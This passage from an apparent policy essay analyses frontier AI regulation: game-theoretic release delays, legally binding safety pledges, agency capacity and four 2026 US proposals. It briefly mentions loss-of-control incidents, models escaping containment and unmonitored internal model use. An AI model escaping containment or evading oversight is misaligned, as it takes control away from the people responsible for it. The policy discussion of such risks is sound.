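If B releases at once, A can impose the sanction without a court by never delaying again. B then gains 1 today but gets 2 instead of 4 on every later release. This threat works if B cares enough about future releases, but fails if B thinks one release could give it a permanent lead.

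Amodei (2026) believes that reputation can also reward caution. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says other companies then become much more interested in those practices. In the first version of the game, a reputational reward would raise the payoff from delaying alone. If that payoff rose above 2, a developer would delay whatever its rival did.

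Anthropic's conduct suggests that this reward has limits. The company promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days. A company in the first version of the game would behave like this, accepting the longer wait only if its rivals had to accept it too. But a company that wanted credit for supporting a strict law it did not expect to pass would also behave this way.

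The game also leaves out the public. If an accident would mostly harm other people, both developers might prefer releasing immediately to a joint delay. Verification and mutual trust can't help then, because the companies have no shared interest in delaying.

### How a pledge becomes legally binding

A legislature can turn a company's promise into a duty without writing the promise itself. SB 53 does this by requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) likewise requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework.

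Under Article 93 of the AI Act, a pledge can also become binding during an investigation. If the Commission accepts commitments that a provider offers in talks about a systemic risk, it can declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case without a formal finding that they broke the rules. The company takes on a precise duty, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that it broke a vague one. The Commission needs technical staff to benefit from this, though, because a company that knows its model better than the officials do may offer commitments that sound impressive but change little.

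A company that tells the public it is keeping a pledge can also give that pledge legal force, as in California's deception claim against OpenAI. Deception claims work best against descriptions of current practice, such as "we monitor every test", because a statement about what a company hopes to do next year is much harder to prove false.

All of this gives companies a reason to promise less, though fines are probably not the main reason. If a company thinks it has a 10% chance of breaking a strict pledge once, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million adds an expected cost of only $100,000, which a frontier developer would hardly notice. It might worry much more about a lawsuit that exposed its internal messages, or a court order that changed how it trained its models. Anthropic describes its new measures as experiments, which is what a cautious lawyer would recommend, but the company may also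 not know whether they will work.

A minimum standard would make vague pledges less attractive. In Nolan's report on the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said SB 53 asks companies for "a voluntary safety plan of your choice". Under the FRONTIER Act, an official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest companies' safeguards were adequate. A company that changed its framework significantly would have to publish its reasons, as in California.

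The law should not discourage every change to a developer's risk policy, because a developer that expects a lawsuit after each revision may leave a bad policy in place. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) urged policymakers to encourage companies to develop their risk management quickly and revise it continually. It suggested that critics look at how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed.

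### Should capacity come first?

Some rules need tests that nobody has invented yet. Khan points out that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors. If a legislature chose a test now, developers might spend years preparing for the wrong one. AISI can replace a bad test as soon as it has a better one, but to change a binding rule, an American agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its decision.

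Even a simple duty can be hard to define. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Khan notes that four years later the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report. Officials with technical experience of AI might avoid a similar delay, which is an argument for hiring them before drafting the rules.

The prospect of litigation can also make developers more guarded, so an agency that had built good relationships with engineers might lose some of its best information when it gained legal powers.

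OpenAI's blueprint follows this reasoning. It would first give CAISI money, skilled staff and secure computers, and only later require developers to submit their most capable models for evaluation. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If developers submitted 40 models a year and CAISI had time to evaluate 15, they could release the other 25 without evaluation. Khan proposes replacing automatic permission with a limited extension, which would also give companies a reason to want CAISI to have enough staff to finish on time.

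The usual reply is that overseers rarely get adequate capacity without a law. A finance ministry has little reason to pay for 200 inspectors who have nothing to enforce, and an agency without legal powers can lose access to models at any time. The Commission planned extra posts for the AI Office because the office had new duties. A law can also make the industry pay for its own supervision, as the Digital Services Act does through fees.

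Neither side's rule always holds. Britain has funded AISI generously without a statute, while the FRONTIER Act would create a demanding law with hardly any agency to carry it out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the Under Secretary who would run the system. This official would have 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks and for licensing verifiers, but the bill authorises no budget or special hiring powers. An earlier draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years and let it pay experts above the normal federal scale.

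The best order for introducing legal duties depends on how much judgement each one requires. Legislators can introduce duties to publish frameworks, give access and protect whistleblowers early, because officials can enforce them with few specialists. Khan considers transparency the part of OpenAI's blueprint closest to ready, since companies and state laws already provide templates. The early duties would also give officials the information they need to write better ones. Compulsory safety tests should wait until the tests work and the agency has enough people to run them.

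OpenAI's blueprint would replace state laws on frontier safety with a federal system. The worst sequence would be to cancel the state laws first. If Congress overrode SB 53 before the federal system was working, developers could have fewer enforceable duties than before.

### How the 2026 proposals combine law and capacity

Four American proposals from 2026 combine law and capacity in different ways.

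| Proposal | Who checks developers | Who can stop a model | State laws on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's blueprint** (June) | CAISI and private assessors it certifies | Nobody | Overrides them |
| **FRONTIER Act** (July) | Private verifiers with a government licence | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Overrides many of them |
| **Anthropic's draft bill** (October) | Private evaluators without a licence | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides many of them |
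| **Amodei's plan** (November) | Government agencies or licensed outsiders, and evaluators inside each company | The government, through a defined administrative process | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

Three of the proposals rely partly or wholly on private assessors. Khan questions whether this is necessary when the United States has only about five frontier developers. Governments usually use private assessors when there are too many companies for their own staff to inspect. With so few developers, a government team might be quicker to set up and harder for the industry to influence.

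Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. In Gujarat, auditors became more accurate when someone rechecked their work and rewarded accuracy. The bill would similarly discourage leniency, but only if the new office had enough staff to discover verifiers' mistakes.

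The bill would also fix one fault in California's law by requiring developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, with no minimum number of injuries. This requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. But the bill's list of definitions does not explain the phrase, which leaves developers room to argue about whether smaller incidents count.

Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) reported that Anthropic's representatives had shown members of Congress a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would have to report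 an imminent risk within 72 hours, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

Critics objected to both the bill's enforcement capacity and its legal powers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider how the public might be harmed without one.

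A court hearing offers some protection against a government that wants to punish a company for political reasons, as Anthropic has reason to fear. But judges would decide every technical question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, so the people with the least expertise would have the final word. Hashim also says the draft has better rules than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it.

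Amodei's November plan is much stronger. It would require companies to assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and it would let the government block internal training as well as releases. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should be a floor rather than a ceiling, and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

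Other critics think the plan is too slow to reduce the danger. Lifland's forecasting model suggests, with great uncertainty, that a 60-to-90-day wait introduced in January 2027 would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months. Lifland wants a pause and an international agreement instead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the voluntary 14-day version as hopelessly short. After Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all when Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

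Amodei's plan would also need a lot of enforcement capacity, because a company would break the 60-day waiting period by using an unreleased model in its own research, which outsiders can't see. The evaluators inside each company would have to know which models its researchers were using and for what. Lifland prefers a limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could probably measure that more easily than they could judge whether a model's safeguards had kept up with its abilities, so a limit might suit a government with few technical experts.
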